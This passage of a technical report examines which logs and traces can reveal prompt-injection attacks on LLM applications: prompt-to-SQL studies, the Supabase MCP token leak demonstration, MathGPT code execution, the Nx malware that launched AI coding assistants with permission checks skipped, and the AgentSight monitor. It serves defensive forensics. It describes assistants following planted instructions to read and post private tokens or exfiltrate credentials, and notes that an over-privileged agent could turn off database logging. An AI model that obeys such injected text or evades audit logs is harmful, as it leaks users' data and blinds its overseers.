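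OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to monitor for abuse without holding the text. OpenAI was testing its Private Safety Processing with early customers in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal, and OpenAI's documentation now requires participating customers to set up storage they control. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also store monitoring data in the customer's cloud.

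Anthropic still requires 30 days of data retention by default and offers eligible customers zero data retention (ZDR) with Fable models only temporarily, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. If customer-controlled storage becomes common, customers may be able to examine more of the evidence themselves, provided their analysts can read what is stored there.

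### Application traces under OpenTelemetry

Because provider logs vary so much, the application trace is often the only record a developer can make uniform across providers. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common field names. A 2025 version advised tools not to capture user input or model output by default, and the 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* still marks the event that contains the chat history as opt-in. Developers can store this event separately from the rest of the trace.

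Besides the model and token counts, a trace without the text can include any error and the reason the model stopped, and should include a conversation identifier when one is available. An analyst can use these fields alone to spot a conversation with forty model calls and a dozen failed tool calls, which is a reason to look further. The analyst can't tell from them whether the person was attacking the assistant or had mistyped an order number.

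Libraries may follow different versions of the standard. The conventions have moved to their own repository, where their status was still "Development" in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, a company that sells infrastructure for AI applications. Under OpenTelemetry's transition plan, existing tools keep producing the older format unless the developer opts in to the latest one. A search for a new field name can therefore miss an application that still uses the old names.

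The setting that controls whether content is recorded also varies. Coralogix, a monitoring company, warns that a widely available library for tracing Anthropic calls uses its own setting instead of the standard one. Changing only the standard setting therefore does not affect what that library records. Developers can check that the setting works by sending a test message, as with Bedrock's invocation log.

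Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, can export OpenTelemetry data if the developer turns this on. By default, each event carries the identity of the application's credential, and Anthropic tells developers to add the end user's identifier to each request. The toolkit also ignores export errors by default. If the monitoring server is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the trace data is lost, so the agent may have been active during a gap in the trace.

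When the application already has a trace open, the toolkit passes the trace's identifier to the agent and on to the shell commands the agent runs. If those commands also produce traces, an analyst can follow a request from the chat page to the command without having to match timestamps.

### How the defaults compare with AWS

The dates in the table are those of the latest documentation for each service.

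| Service and date | Customer's record by default | How the customer can keep the text | Provider's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, June 2026 | Log entries without prompts, saved only if the customer routes them | Message logging at a gateway | Depends on Microsoft's terms |
| Google Vertex AI, August 2026 | Administrative changes; model calls normally need data-access logging | Request-response logging to BigQuery | Depends on Google's terms; at least 30 days for Anthropic's Covered Models |
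| OpenAI API, November 2026 | Responses API: response data for at least 30 days; Chat Completions: no stored text | Stored responses, or the application's own trace | Up to 30 days, including prompts and responses, unless ZDR or similar terms apply |
| Anthropic API, November 2026 | Usage reports; no model calls in the Activity Feed | The application's own trace | At least 30 days for Covered Models; little or nothing for others; up to two years if flagged |
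| OpenTelemetry trace, August 2026 | Model, token counts and errors, once the developer has set up tracing | Opt-in content capture | None from tracing itself |

AWS records metadata by default and content only if the customer enables it. OpenTelemetry works in much the same way once tracing is on. Azure and Google customers also have to enable content logging, but they may have to enable a usable record of each call too, whereas CloudTrail records ordinary Bedrock calls without any setup. Anthropic's developer platform provides usage totals by default and leaves developers to log the text themselves.

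OpenAI's Responses API is an exception because it keeps content unless the developer or a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement prevents it. Of these services, it is therefore the most likely to have the text of an attack that nobody prepared for, at least for the first month.

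## Database records: attacks that turn prompts into SQL

Many applications let a language model write queries in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and then run whatever it writes. An attacker who can influence the model can therefore reach the database without connecting to it directly. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) presented the first study of these attacks, which they call prompt-to-SQL injections.

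### The 2023 experiments and later work

The researchers built a job-listings site with a chatbot, a PostgreSQL 14 database and LangChain, a popular library for connecting models to other software. LangChain gives the model the user's question and a description of the tables. The model writes a query, LangChain runs it, and the model turns the result into an answer. The simpler version, called a chain, runs one query per question, while the other, called an agent, lets the model request several. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so only the model and its instructions protected the data.

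The researchers tested seven attacks. Three used LangChain's default prompt, which did not forbid any kind of query. On request, the chatbot deleted a table, changed a user's phone number and listed the contents of the users table. The researchers then told the model never to change data and, in a separate test, to return only the current user's records. Direct prompt injections got past both instructions. The last two attacks were indirect and used text planted in a job listing. One made the chatbot tell other users that there were no jobs. The other, which needs an agent, made the chatbot replace a user's e-mail address with the attacker's and then answer the user's original question without mentioning the malicious listing.

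The team ran each attack 30 times with GPT-3.5. All succeeded every time, except that the false answer about jobs worked in only 60% of attempts on the agent.

The team then tried six other models. Two open models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run an agent. All the attacks except the e-mail attack worked on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, in most cases with rewritten prompts. The team could not reproduce the e-mail attack on GPT-4. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but either revealed the attack in the answer or kept repeating the update. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the same queries would leave the same records today.

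The conference version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), reports that the problem also affects the LlamaIndex library and identifies vulnerabilities in five real applications.

The 2023 chatbot had unlimited access, which a careful developer would not give it. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system with access control. Its employee database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers, and the system could read the private table only when a privileged user was asking. The attacker planted an instruction inside a department's name in the public table. When a privileged user later asked an ordinary question, the agent that wrote the SQL could read the instruction, fetch the numbers and get another agent to e-mail them out.

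Of the five models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt to send the numbers by e-mail. GPT-4.1 mini leaked them about once every four to nine questions, and GPT-4.1 about once every 17 to 56. When the instruction was to copy the numbers into the public table instead, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked them too, about once in 78 questions on the smallest database and once in 450 or 500 on the larger ones. Access control worked as designed throughout. Each query ran with the rights of someone who was allowed to read the private table, so there was no error for the database to log.

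Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) make a similar point in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* about web attacks that pass through a model. The model carries the attacker's input to a component, such as a database, that trusts the model's output, but it usually doesn't create the vulnerability.

### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a prompt-to-SQL attack on a coding assistant connected to Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The assistant connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which AI applications call outside tools. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a developer using the assistant in Cursor, a code editor. The assistant connects to the database as "service_role", an account exempt from row-level security, the PostgreSQL rules that limit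 which rows an account can read or change.

The attacker poses as a customer and files a support ticket that contains instructions for Cursor, the developer's AI assistant. When the developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets, it reads the message and follows the instructions. It copies the contents of a private table called integration_tokens into the ticket as a new message. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

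*When AI Has Root*, a post by Pomerium, which sells access gateways, describes the accounts involved. The public support form used an account that could only create the customer's own tickets and messages. Human support staff used an account that could not access sensitive tables. Only the developer's assistant could read the tokens, and it did so without violating any database permission.

The following table lists the records that could show each step.

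| Step | Record that would show it | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files the ticket | The ticket's row in support_messages, with the full instructions | Nothing, unless someone has edited or deleted the row |
| The developer asks for the latest tickets | Application trace or invocation log | Content capture |
| The assistant reads the ticket | SQL statement in the database log; the text itself in the trace or invocation log | Logging of reads; content capture |
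| The model requests the private table | Tool call in the trace or invocation log | Content capture |
| The database returns the tokens | SQL statement, without the rows; the rows in the trace or in the invocation log of the next model call | Logging of reads; content capture |
| The assistant posts the tokens | A new row in support_messages; SQL statement in the database log | Nothing for the row; logging of data changes for the statement |
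| The attacker opens the ticket | Web server log, as an ordinary page view | Request logging |

On default settings, the best evidence would be in the ticket table, which isn't a log. One message on the ticket would contain the attacker's instructions, and another would contain the stolen tokens. An investigator could guess that the assistant had followed the instructions, but the two rows wouldn't prove it, because a member of staff with access to the tokens could have pasted them in. To rule that out, the investigator needs the trace, the invocation log or the SQL statements.

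The company that owns the database may not control all of these logs. Cursor runs on the developer's computer and may call the model through Cursor's own account, in which case any invocation log would belong to Cursor or the model provider. The database log may therefore be the only record of the two queries that the company can get without asking anyone else.

The developer may also have approved both queries. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that most MCP clients, including Cursor, ask the user to approve each tool call, but warns that users tire of approving calls and that part of a call may be off screen. A trace that records the approval would therefore show that the developer clicked a button, but not that they read the query.

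This was a demonstration, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used it against a real customer. Supabase stated in September 2025 that no customer had been reported to have suffered a data leak through MCP. Some later accounts are less clear about this. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, lists it as the "Supabase Incident", and Pomerium's subtitle calls it a data leak. The lack of reports is only modest reassurance, though, because a database on default settings would not have logged the read, so someone would have had to notice the tokens in the ticket.

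Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, which would have stopped the assistant from posting the tokens. Supabase concedes that prompt injection remains the main concern even in that mode, since the assistant can still read and display private data. At the time, customers ran the MCP server themselves or used one hosted by a third party. Supabase has since added a hosted server, so the company may now also have some records of tool calls.

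### What PostgreSQL and pgAudit can log

By default, PostgreSQL logs the text of queries that fail but does not log successful queries. PostgreSQL's *Error Reporting and Logging* gives the default threshold as "ERROR", which covers any statement the server rejects.

In the 2023 experiments, when the researchers first asked the restricted chatbot to delete the users table, the model wrote only the word "REFUSE" instead of a query. If LangChain sent this to the database like any other query, PostgreSQL would have logged a syntax error. A later prompt did delete the table, but it would have left no line in the default log. An investigator reading that log might conclude that the defence had worked.

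Restricting the chatbot's database account makes the default log more useful. Pedro and colleagues recommend two database roles, a read-only one for the chatbot and another for the rest of the application. If an injected prompt then makes the chatbot try to delete a table, PostgreSQL refuses and logs the statement with the error. PostgreSQL should also refuse and log the write in the Supabase demonstration, if read-only mode lets the attempt reach the database. A read-only role would not help with the read of integration_tokens, because that query succeeds.

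An administrator can log successful statements by changing the log_statement setting. The "ddl" level logs changes to the structure of the database, such as creating or deleting a table. "mod" adds changes to the data, and "all" adds everything else, including reads. The Center for Internet Security's benchmark for PostgreSQL 13 recommends "ddl" unless the organisation's logging policy directs otherwise. That level would have recorded the deleted table in the 2023 experiments, but not the changed e-mail address or the read of Supabase tokens.

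PostgreSQL writes these entries before it runs the statement, so an entry doesn't prove that the statement succeeded. The investigator can check for an error from the same session. If the administrator has also turned on duration logging, PostgreSQL adds a line when a statement completes.

Some companies log only slow queries, to find performance problems. A log with a threshold of 250 milliseconds might record someone copying a table of two million orders, but it would almost certainly miss someone reading a table with a dozen tokens.

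pgAudit, an open-source extension for PostgreSQL, provides more detailed records. It too logs nothing until an administrator selects the classes of statement to record, such as READ, WRITE or DDL. Its main advantage is that it can write a separate entry for each table that a query uses, with the table's full name. An analyst can then search for integration_tokens directly instead of interpreting SQL. This matters because a query can assemble a table's name from fragments while it runs. pgAudit's documentation gives an example in which the standard log contains only the fragments, while pgAudit also records the finished command and the name of the table.

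pgAudit can also log the number of rows that a statement returned or changed. This option is off by default, but for an investigation it is one of the most useful. A read of the users table that returns one row is probably a customer checking an address, while one that returns 40,000 probably isn't.

The following table compares the settings for three of the actions described above.

| Setting | Deleting a table | Changing an e-mail address | Reading a private table |
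|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL default | Only if it fails | Only if it fails | Only if it fails |
| log_statement = ddl | Logged | Only if it fails | Only if it fails |
| log_statement = mod | Logged | Logged | Only if it fails |
| log_statement = all | Logged | Logged | Logged as SQL text |
| pgAudit with READ, WRITE and DDL, plus table names and row counts | Logged with the table's name | Logged with the table's name and number of rows | Logged with the table's name and number of rows |

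Reads often go unlogged because there are so many of them. pgAudit's documentation warns that some settings can generate an enormous volume of entries, slow the database and fill the disk. An administrator can avoid much of this by using object auditing, which logs only statements that access selected tables. For the shop, this could mean logging every read of customer addresses and payment tokens but none of the product catalogue. However, someone has to add each new table to the selection, which is easy to forget.

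Cloud customers should check which log contains their SQL queries. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* explains that Cloud Audit Logs record administrative and maintenance operations on a managed database, while pgAudit records the SQL itself. A team that checks only Cloud Audit Logs will not see the queries.

Detailed logs can also contain a copy of the stolen data. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant read the tokens and then wrote them into a message, so the second SQL statement probably included them. If the database logged data changes, anyone who could read the log could also read the tokens.

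### Valid queries from a shared account

Even a complete statement log may not identify the person responsible, because all of the support assistant's customers share one service account. In one of the 2023 attacks, a user logged in as number 1 asked for user 2's e-mail address. The model added both numbers as conditions, and the query returned nothing. When the user claimed to be user 2, the model dropped the restriction and the attack worked. In a database log, the successful query would look just like one that the real user 2 had caused. Only the application trace, which includes the customer's login, would distinguish them.

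Pedro and colleagues also tested a defence in which the application rewrites each query from the model so that it can reach only the current user's rows. The rewriting adds the user's number to the SQL, so a full statement log would include that number in every rewritten query. In their tests, rewriting took an average of 1.87 milliseconds per query. Some developers instead put a trace identifier in an SQL comment, which lets an analyst find the matching request but doesn't restrict what the query can read.

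Sharing an account between several programs causes the same problem on a larger scale. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases. In 81.5% of them, the setup instructions asked for more privileges than the code appeared to need. In the team's demonstration, malicious text led an analytics server, meant only to read data, to delete a table of users. The audit log accurately recorded an administrative operation by a valid account, but it did not show that the program was not supposed to delete anything. If a maintenance program had used the same account, the log would not have shown which program had deleted the table.

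Their proposed tool, MAP, runs on the same machine as the MCP server and the database. It identifies the process that sent each query and blocks queries outside that process's role. It added an average of 28 microseconds per query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%. MAP would distinguish the analytics program from the maintenance program, but not one customer of the support assistant from another.

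Excessive privileges can also make the log unreliable. Of the 254 servers, 47 explicitly requested root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of these only read and inserted data. A PostgreSQL superuser can change the logging settings, and pgAudit cannot reliably audit superusers, according to its documentation. An assistant with such an account could turn off the log and then read the tokens, and the statement that changed the setting might be the last useful entry.

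The database log also doesn't record the rows a query returned. An investigator who has to notify customers whose addresses leaked can rerun the logged query, but the data may have changed since. Running it on a backup from the day of the original query would give a more accurate result. The application trace or invocation log may have the actual rows.

A harmful query is often valid SQL that the account is allowed to run. In the attack that made the chatbot deny that there were any jobs, the query itself was harmless. It retrieved the job descriptions the user wanted, and the database returned them correctly. One of the descriptions contained malicious text that caused the model to answer falsely. No database setting would reveal this attack, although a search of the job listings for text addressed to a model might. When the user types the malicious instructions, the prompt is better evidence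 than the query, and *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024) tested whether models could find such attacks in invocation logs.

### Detection rules and their false alarms

All of the rules below require a separate database account for the feature that uses the model, and log lines that include the account's name. Otherwise an analyst can't separate the assistant's queries from those of the rest of the website. PostgreSQL can also log an application name, but the client sets it, so it is easier to fake than an account name.

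The shop's assistant needs only the orders, products and returns tables, so any read of another table by its account should raise an alert. This rule requires pgAudit's READ class with table names turned on. *Systematization of Knowledge* argues that this kind of unusual read made the Supabase attack detectable, because no normal support workflow would read the integration_tokens table.

That is true of a support assistant, but the assistant in the demonstration was a developer's coding tool. A developer fixing a broken integration may have a good reason to read the tokens, and a coding assistant may use almost any table within a month. For such a tool, choosing a few sensitive tables and alerting on every read of them is more practical. The developer can then confirm whether the read was intentional.

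For the shop's assistant, most false alarms would come from new software releases that use new tables, and from the model choosing the wrong table. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a day and the model chooses the wrong table for one in every thousand, the rule would produce ten false alarms a day. Agents also look up the database's structure before they write a query, and these lookups can appear as reads of PostgreSQL's system tables. pgAudit has a setting that leaves out queries that use only those tables.

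The rule cannot detect theft from a table that the feature normally uses. If a customer persuades the assistant to show somebody else's order, the assistant reads the orders table, as it does for legitimate requests.

**A feature that should only read data makes a change.** If the assistant only answers questions, its account should never delete a table, change an address or insert a row. Logging at the "mod" level is enough to detect these changes, and the volume is low because the account should produce no such entries. If the account has only read permission, the default log is enough to show attempts that the database rejects.

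Teams should keep the rule even on connections configured as read-only. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) found a flaw in Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL that let a caller bypass its read-only restriction. Anthropic had already deprecated the server, but people were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week.

Scheduled maintenance sets off this alert if it uses the assistant's account, which is another reason to give the assistant its own account. Reporting code that creates temporary tables can also set it off, because PostgreSQL logs these as structural changes. A harmless request such as "please cancel my order" may also lead the model to attempt an update. These attempts are still worth reviewing, since they show that the model will try to change data when a customer asks.

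The rule would have caught the tokens being written into the ticket, but only after the assistant had read them. It also works poorly for features that have to write to the database. If the support assistant normally posts replies to tickets, an insert into support_messages is routine, and the analyst needs the first rule to tell where the contents came from.

One rule detects **a query for a different customer's records** by comparing the customer number in the application trace with the one in the SQL statement. It would catch the user who claimed to be user 2, whom the other two rules would miss. It works only if the database logs reads, each query can be reliably matched to its trace, and the SQL contains a customer number. If the query looks up an order number instead, the analyst must find out who owns the order. If the application sends the customer number as a separate parameter,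 pgAudit omits it unless the administrator has turned on parameter logging.

Staff who help customers over the phone would set off this alert constantly, so the rule should exclude their accounts or check that they had an open case for the customer. Couples who share an account or order for each other would also cause some false alarms. The rule needs an exception for public data, because a customer who asks what other people thought of a kettle should get other customers' reviews.

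A query with no customer number can be more serious, since it may return every customer's records. The shop can use pgAudit's row counts to flag queries that return unusually many rows. If most questions about orders return fewer than 20 rows, an alert at 200 would catch a crude attempt to copy the table. It would also go off for a café that has ordered every day for a year, and it would miss an attacker who took ten rows at a time.

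## Shell and process records: code execution and hijacked coding assistants

Some applications let a model write Python or shell commands and then run them on a server or a developer's computer. The downstream record is then whatever the operating system keeps about its processes. Some monitoring tools record the files a process opened and the network connections it made, as well as the new process itself, its parent (the process that started it), the account and the command line. Such records would have captured most of one well-known attack but almost nothing of another.

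### MathGPT: code that ran inside the application

MathGPT was a public web application that answered maths questions with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 was bad at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs, so MathGPT used it to write Python code, ran the code, and displayed the code and the answer. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, includes a case from early 2023 involving MathGPT.

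PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, attributes the exercise to Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp. Stumpp suspected from the answers that MathGPT ran whatever code the model wrote, and confirmed it with a harmless prompt. Another prompt made the application print its environment variables, the settings that a program receives when it starts. These included MathGPT's key for GPT-3, which a thief could have used at the owner's expense. A third prompt produced an endless loop that hung the application until its server restarted. After Stumpp reported the problem, the operators filtered some prompts and replaced the key, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

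A process log would probably not have shown that the key was exposed. The code ran in the application's Python interpreter, which was already running. Python copies the environment variables into memory when it starts, so printing them later creates no child process and opens no file. The output went to Stumpp over the existing web connection, and the request to OpenAI looked like a request for any other question. The endless loop would have been easier to notice, but only as heavy processor use followed by a restart, which an ordinary bug could also cause.

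The best evidence was the Python code in the model's reply. An application trace or invocation log with content capture would have contained both the code and the prompt that caused it.

Process records would have been more useful if MathGPT had started a new Python process for each question. Process auditing could then have recorded the code itself if it was passed on the command line, but probably only a file name if the code was first saved to a temporary file. Running the code in a separate container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes) that held no keys would also have protected the key. Almost no maths question requires a shell or an outside connection, so either one in that container would be worth an alert.

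### The Nx packages: malware that prompted AI assistants

Developers install Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, from the public registry npm. In August 2025, an attacker stole the project's publishing token and uploaded malicious versions. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the Nx team's account of the incident, reports that Nx had about 6 million installs a week and that the malicious packages were available for four hours. According to the maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), the first malicious version appeared at 6:32 pm US Eastern time on 26 August, and npm removed all eight versions of the main package at 10:44 pm. Two smaller packages stayed up until the next morning.

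*s1ngularity*, Kurmi's (2025) analysis for the security company StepSecurity, describes a script called telemetry.js that each malicious package ran as soon as it was installed. On Windows, the script stopped immediately. On other systems, it collected environment variables, asked GitHub's command-line tool for the developer's access token and read the npm settings file. It also checked for the command-line versions of three AI assistants, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the assistant with an option that skips permission requests. The prompt told the assistant to list files that might contain secrets and save the list to /tmp/inventory.txt. The script then uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

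Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets publicly leaked. The attacker later used stolen GitHub tokens to make at least 6,700 private repositories public.

The AI assistants contributed little to this. In different samples, Wiz found at least one assistant on about half of the victims' machines, and GitGuardian (2025), which searches code for leaked credentials, found one on 33%. GitGuardian counted 366 systems where the malware targeted assistants, and only 95 of those wrote the inventory file. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions in Wiz's sample, and Gemini's default folder restrictions blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the 20,000 files the malware uploaded, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole leak.

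Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, says the local AI tool helped the malware find and steal GitHub and npm tokens. That may have happened on some machines, but in the code Kurmi published, the script gets the GitHub token directly from GitHub's own tool.

### What process records could show in the Nx case

Kurmi installed one of the malicious versions on GitHub's build service, with StepSecurity's monitoring tool running. The log showed that npm install started Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, to run telemetry.js. That process then started several others, including the GitHub command that prints the user's token. The tool also flagged connections to GitHub's programming interface, because installing a package doesn't normally require them. Developers run the GitHub command all the time, so an investigator with only a list of programs might have dismissed it. It was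 suspicious here because its parent process was running telemetry.js.

The record of an AI assistant starting could have contained even better evidence, because the malware passed its entire prompt to the assistant as a command-line argument. A process log with full arguments should include the attacker's instructions word for word, so the company could read them without an invocation log or the model provider's help. This is an inference from the code, since the only child process that Kurmi names from the test is the GitHub command. Wiz found three different prompts, each in particular versions of Nx, so the prompt would also help identify which version had run.

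Some logs record more of the prompt than others. On Linux, the audit service auditd records program starts only after an administrator adds a rule for them. It can then log the full arguments, but it also logs a shorter "process title", which the kernel cuts off at 128 bytes. Splunk's *Analytics Story* lists three detections for this malware, which Google calls QUIETVAULT. Splunk says one of them searches the process title for AI command-line tools started with permission checks turned off. The option that turns off the checks comes before the prompt on the command line, so it should fit within the 128 bytes, but most of the prompt would not.

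All three detections use auditd, which runs on Linux. GitGuardian estimates that 85% of the infected systems were Macs, so these rules would have missed most of the victims. They will also flag developers who deliberately skip permission checks, for example to let an agent work unattended in a container. An AI assistant whose parent process is a package's install script is a much stronger sign of an attack.

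Even a complete command line doesn't show whether the assistant followed the malware's prompt. If Claude refused, the log would still contain the start of the process and the whole prompt. Later child processes that search files would suggest that it complied, but their absence wouldn't show that it refused, because an assistant can search with its own built-in functions without starting any child processes.

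The inventory file is more direct evidence. According to OSV's advisory, any user who has the file has been affected. Its absence proves little, because most of the targeted assistants never wrote it and the malware stole tokens without it. Many systems also empty /tmp when they restart, and a restart soon after infection was quite likely because the malware added a shutdown command to the files that run when a terminal opens.

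The following table compares what full process monitoring, including files and connections, should show for the two attacks.

| Evidence | MathGPT's exposed key | Nx malware |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child processes | No new process | npm starts Node, which starts GitHub's tool and any AI assistant it finds |
| Command line | Only the application's normal start | The skipped permission checks and the prompt, if the log keeps full arguments |
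| Files | None opened to read the key | npm settings, shell start-up files and /tmp/inventory.txt |
| Connections | The usual ones to the user and OpenAI | GitHub, and the assistant's model provider |

GitHub held the most useful record of the upload. Wiz advises organisations to search GitHub's audit log for new repositories with the distinctive name the attacker used. But the malware often created these repositories in developers' personal accounts, which the employer's logs didn't cover. Wiz notified more than 50 major organisations, and the vast majority said they hadn't heard of the attack before.

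### Why shell history is weak evidence

Kurmi advises developers to check their command history for AI assistants that ran with dangerous options. This takes a minute and is worth doing, but finding nothing is very weak evidence that no assistant ran that way.

A shell such as Bash keeps a history so that users can recall commands they have typed, and by default it does this only in interactive sessions. The Nx malware started commands directly from Node, without a shell, so the shell history didn't record them. Coding agents often use a shell, but usually a non-interactive one, which doesn't save history either.

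Shell history might show that the developer had typed `npm install`, but some victims never ran that command. Several versions of Nx Console, an extension for the editor VS Code, fetched the latest Nx package to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an employee whose machine was infected through this extension. Within 72 hours, an attacker had administrator rights in the company's AWS account. Mandiant's investigators established that the malware had tried to use an AI tool on the employee's machine, though the report doesn't specify which record showed this.

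Shell history also omits the parent process, and Bash doesn't save the time of each command by default. The user can edit or delete the history file, and so can malware running under the same account.

Process auditing is better because the kernel handles every program start, whether a person, a script or an AI agent requested it. An ordinary user account normally can't change the audit log. For laptops, a company will usually want an endpoint sensor, which is security software that records activity on a machine and sends it to a central server. Good sensors cover Macs as well as Windows, and the central copy survives if someone wipes the laptop.

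Containers need their own monitoring because a build job may run in one for only three minutes before the system deletes the container and any logs inside it. Tools such as Falco and Tracee can monitor containers from the host machine and record which container each process belonged to. Google Cloud recommends monitoring containers for unexpected processes, outbound connections and commands that explore the system. This monitoring would not have caught the printing of MathGPT's key, because printing the key caused no new process or connection.

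### Transcripts and telemetry from coding agents

Coding agents also keep their own records, which can fill some gaps in a process log. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves a plain-text transcript of each session in the user's home folder. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2025, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default. A transcript contains the prompts, the replies, and the tool calls with their results, so it is in effect an application trace that requires no setup. OpenAI's Codex also saves its sessions in the home folder.

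On a machine where the Nx malware started Claude, a transcript could show whether Claude refused, which the process log could not. Investigators should copy the transcripts before the 30 days run out. Malware could also delete them, because the user's account controls them, as it does shell history. In the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, the attackers ran the agent themselves, so any local transcripts would have been on their own machines.

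A company can get a central copy of some of this information by turning on telemetry, which sends events from the agent to a monitoring server. In late 2025, OpenTelemetry export was off by default in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Even with it on, Claude Code and Codex left out the text of the user's prompts unless an administrator changed another setting, while Gemini CLI included prompts unless someone turned them off. A company that turned on export in all three tools but kept the default prompt settings could therefore have prompts only from Gemini CLI without realising it.

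Logging user prompts would have helped with the Nx malware, which gave its instructions to the assistant as if it were the user. Such logging is much less useful against indirect prompt injection, where the user's prompt is harmless and the malicious text arrives in the result of a tool call. Capturing that text requires logging tool results too, and these can contain source code and credentials.

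Google Cloud recommends monitoring AI agent logs and process execution for unusual searches as closely as companies monitor administrators' command-line tools. An analyst still has to match the two kinds of record, which can be hard when an agent runs hundreds of commands in an hour.

### AgentSight: linking model traffic to process events

A process log records an action but not the instruction behind it. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to summarise GitHub issues and update some documentation. Hidden instructions in one of the issues cause the agent to read the developer's AWS credentials, send them to an outside server and delete the project's version history. Because the agent has the developer's permissions, the logs contain only apparently legitimate tool calls.

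Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, make the same point about deleting a file. The system log would look the same whether the user requested the deletion or the agent followed instructions in a poisoned document. They rate ordinary logging as unable to explain why an agent took a dangerous action, and tracing as only partly able to. These ratings support the case for their own system, but the deletion example is convincing without them.

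*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that records both an agent's model traffic and its actions. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. The tool doesn't require changes to the agent, which is useful for commercial agents whose code a company can't modify.

AgentSight collects two streams of data. For the first, it attaches to the functions that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL use to send and receive data, where it can read the prompt just before encryption and the reply just after decryption. The second comes from the kernel and includes new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

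The tool then uses three clues to link the streams. It traces each process back to the agent through its parent processes. It looks for actions in a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's reply. It also compares the reply with the arguments of later system calls. If a reply mentions a file and the agent then opens it, the two events probably belong together. AgentSight then gives the combined trace to a second language model, which acts as a security analyst and returns an explanation and a confidence score.

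Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead with Claude Code on an Ubuntu server, running three tasks three times each with and without AgentSight.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

AgentSight made tasks take 2.9% longer on average, and writing code took 4.9% longer. These numbers are rough because they come from three runs per task, with no reported spread. A model's response time can easily vary by more than the 1.1 seconds that AgentSight added to the coding task. Even so, the slowdown seems small enough for everyday use, though the second model's fees are an added cost.

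AgentSight was tested on one prompt injection. A coding agent was asked to download and build a project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them, read the file that lists the system's user accounts and sent it to another server, in a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, from the download of the page to the transfer of the file. The second model gave the trace a high attack score because the actions did not fit the task.

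The other two tests were about performance. In one, AgentSight detected that a research agent was stuck in a loop, repeating a web search with the wrong arguments. In the other, six coding agents worked on the same repository, and the trace of 3,153 merged events showed that they were delaying each other by locking files.

One successful detection shows that the method can work, but not how often. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, which matters because the tool would check thousands of ordinary coding sessions. The second model also reads the attacker's text as part of the trace, so an attacker could try to inject instructions into it too.

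The links between the streams can also fail. If the developer takes ten seconds to approve a command, the command runs long after the half-second window, so AgentSight has to rely on the process tree and matching arguments. If an agent uses an unsupported encryption library, AgentSight captures only the kernel events.

For MathGPT, AgentSight could have captured the prompt and the Python code from the model traffic, even though the code caused no suspicious process event. The record would be less complete for the Nx malware. It could include the prompt, Claude's reply and any file searches that followed, but the prompt would look as if the developer had written it. AgentSight's filter keeps only the agent and its descendants, so it would leave out the install script that sent the prompt, which was Claude's parent process. An investigator would need an ordinary process log to find the script.

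## Browser and network records: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An attacker can get data out of an application through an image in the model's reply, without a database query or a shell command. Browsers fetch images automatically, and an image's web address can contain stolen text. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked this way. Copilot is an assistant for Outlook, Teams and the other Office applications, and it answers questions by searching the user's e-mail, files and chats.

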